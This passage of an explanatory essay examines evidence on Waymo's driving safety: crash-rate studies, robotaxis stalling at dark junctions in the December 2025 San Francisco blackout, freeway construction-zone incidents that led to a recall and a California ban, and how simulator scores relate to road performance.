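Rear-end crashes can make up a large share of autonomous cars' crashes without happening at a high rate. Zhou and colleagues took the large share of such crashes among California's autonomous cars in 2018 as a sign of excessive caution. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars, with a range from 65% less to 3% more. This gives no sign that Waymo's driving makes other drivers hit its cars from behind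 unusually often.

These results don't carry over to other companies. T-bone crashes made up 12 of the 41 driverless Cruise crashes in the study and 11 of Waymo's 64, but Cruise published no comparable mileage, so nobody can calculate its crash rate. Even for Waymo, the mileage and the incident reports come from the company. Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a service "safe", because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

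### Junctions without power in San Francisco

A driverless car can block a junction for an hour without adding to any of these figures. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists alongside the low crash rates.

The largest documented case began on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. City officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes by Waymo cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. Waymo later told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to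 Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when it was unclear whether a car could go, it sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker and waited for the answer. Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the cars coped early on but that requests piled up in the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

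A queue like this can grow quickly. In an invented example, ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. They keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. A simulated test needs a whole fleet sharing a limited number of workers to reveal this problem. Repeated tests of one car at one dark junction would never show it.

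Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone may have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent. This is the same deadlock as in the two-driver game, and only remote staff can resolve it.

Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It now gives the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, and it promised better emergency procedures. Crossing more decisively should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check at some of the junctions where the software's confidence is lowest.

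On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck again, this time in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). No signal failure caused the gridlock, so it doesn't test the December changes.

### Closed lanes on freeways

On freeways, Waymo's cars have had more trouble with road works than with negotiating gaps with other drivers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety agency NHTSA, covers 3,871 driving systems. It reports that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane into active road works.

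According to the filing, the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception error, which a simulator would hide if it gave the agent perfect information. A simulator could expose the second, a weighting error, if the designer included a scene in which the easiest way to avoid a hazard leads into a closed lane.

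Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that after that return, three more cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had allowed it, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

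Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and no car crashed, so a benchmark that scores only collisions and completed missions could have counted all three drives as successes.

### From a fleet's record to a policy's score

Waymo's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, driving software, remote staff and decisions about where and when to operate. An operator can lower its crash rate at intersections by routing cars around the worst left turns, without changing how they drive. So the drop from 404 injury crashes to 15 is evidence that this service rarely has serious crashes at junctions, but not that self-play works or that a policy with a high score in SMARTS or nuPlan would do as well.

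The two kinds of evidence also differ greatly in scale. Teoh and colleagues' figures work out to one T-bone or angle crash per 2.2 million miles, or one per nearly 9 million crossings if a city car passes four junctions a mile. A policy with 1,000 crash-free simulated crossings could have a true crash rate of 0.37%, about 30,000 times the road figure. A good simulator score can't show that a policy matches the road record, but poor results in realistic simulated traffic are a good reason to keep that policy off public roads.

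The direct way to test whether simulator scores predict road performance would be to compare the scores and crash rates of several versions of the same software. Waymo's published totals don't allow this because they pool all its releases. Crashes are also too rare. At one intersection injury crash per 18 million miles, each version would have to drive about 420 million miles for researchers to reliably detect that one crashes twice as often as another. Near misses and hard braking would be more practical measures. A researcher could run the same software at 50 junctions, both in simulation and on the road, and check whether it has trouble at the same ones.

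Waymo has also run its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about emergencies, but they compare the software with the human drivers in those crashes and don't test whether the simulator correctly predicts what the software does on a road.

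### Steps between the simulator and the road

Designers can close part of the gap before a car drives alone, and each step supplies something that the simulator lacks.

When people control the other cars in the simulator with a steering wheel and a screen, the policy has to deal with real hesitation and misunderstandings. But a simulated crash can't injure them, so they may push in more often than they would on the road. Paying them for reaching their destination and docking their pay for crashes should help.

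A test track adds real sensors, tyres and brakes. A team can stage a double merge at full speed with trained drivers, or pull a dummy pedestrian onto the crossing in the middle of a left turn. But the drivers know in advance what will happen, so a track is better for testing perception and braking than for testing negotiation.

In shadow driving, a person drives on public roads while the software runs in the background and records what it would have done. This tests perception on real streets at no added risk. If the software would have turned left where the person waited, the record shows the disagreement but, as with log replay, doesn't show whether the oncoming driver would have braked.

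**Supervised driving.** The software drives and a person sits ready to take over. Strangers on public roads react to the policy's own moves only at this stage. Companies with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million*, 2026). They must report when a safety driver took control because of a failure or other concern.

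Takeovers are hard to interpret. A nervous safety driver may step in when the car is only edging forward to see whether an oncoming driver will yield, and a relaxed one may let a risky turn go ahead. Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the takeover by replaying the next few seconds in a simulator, but the estimate again depends on how the simulated oncoming driver reacts.
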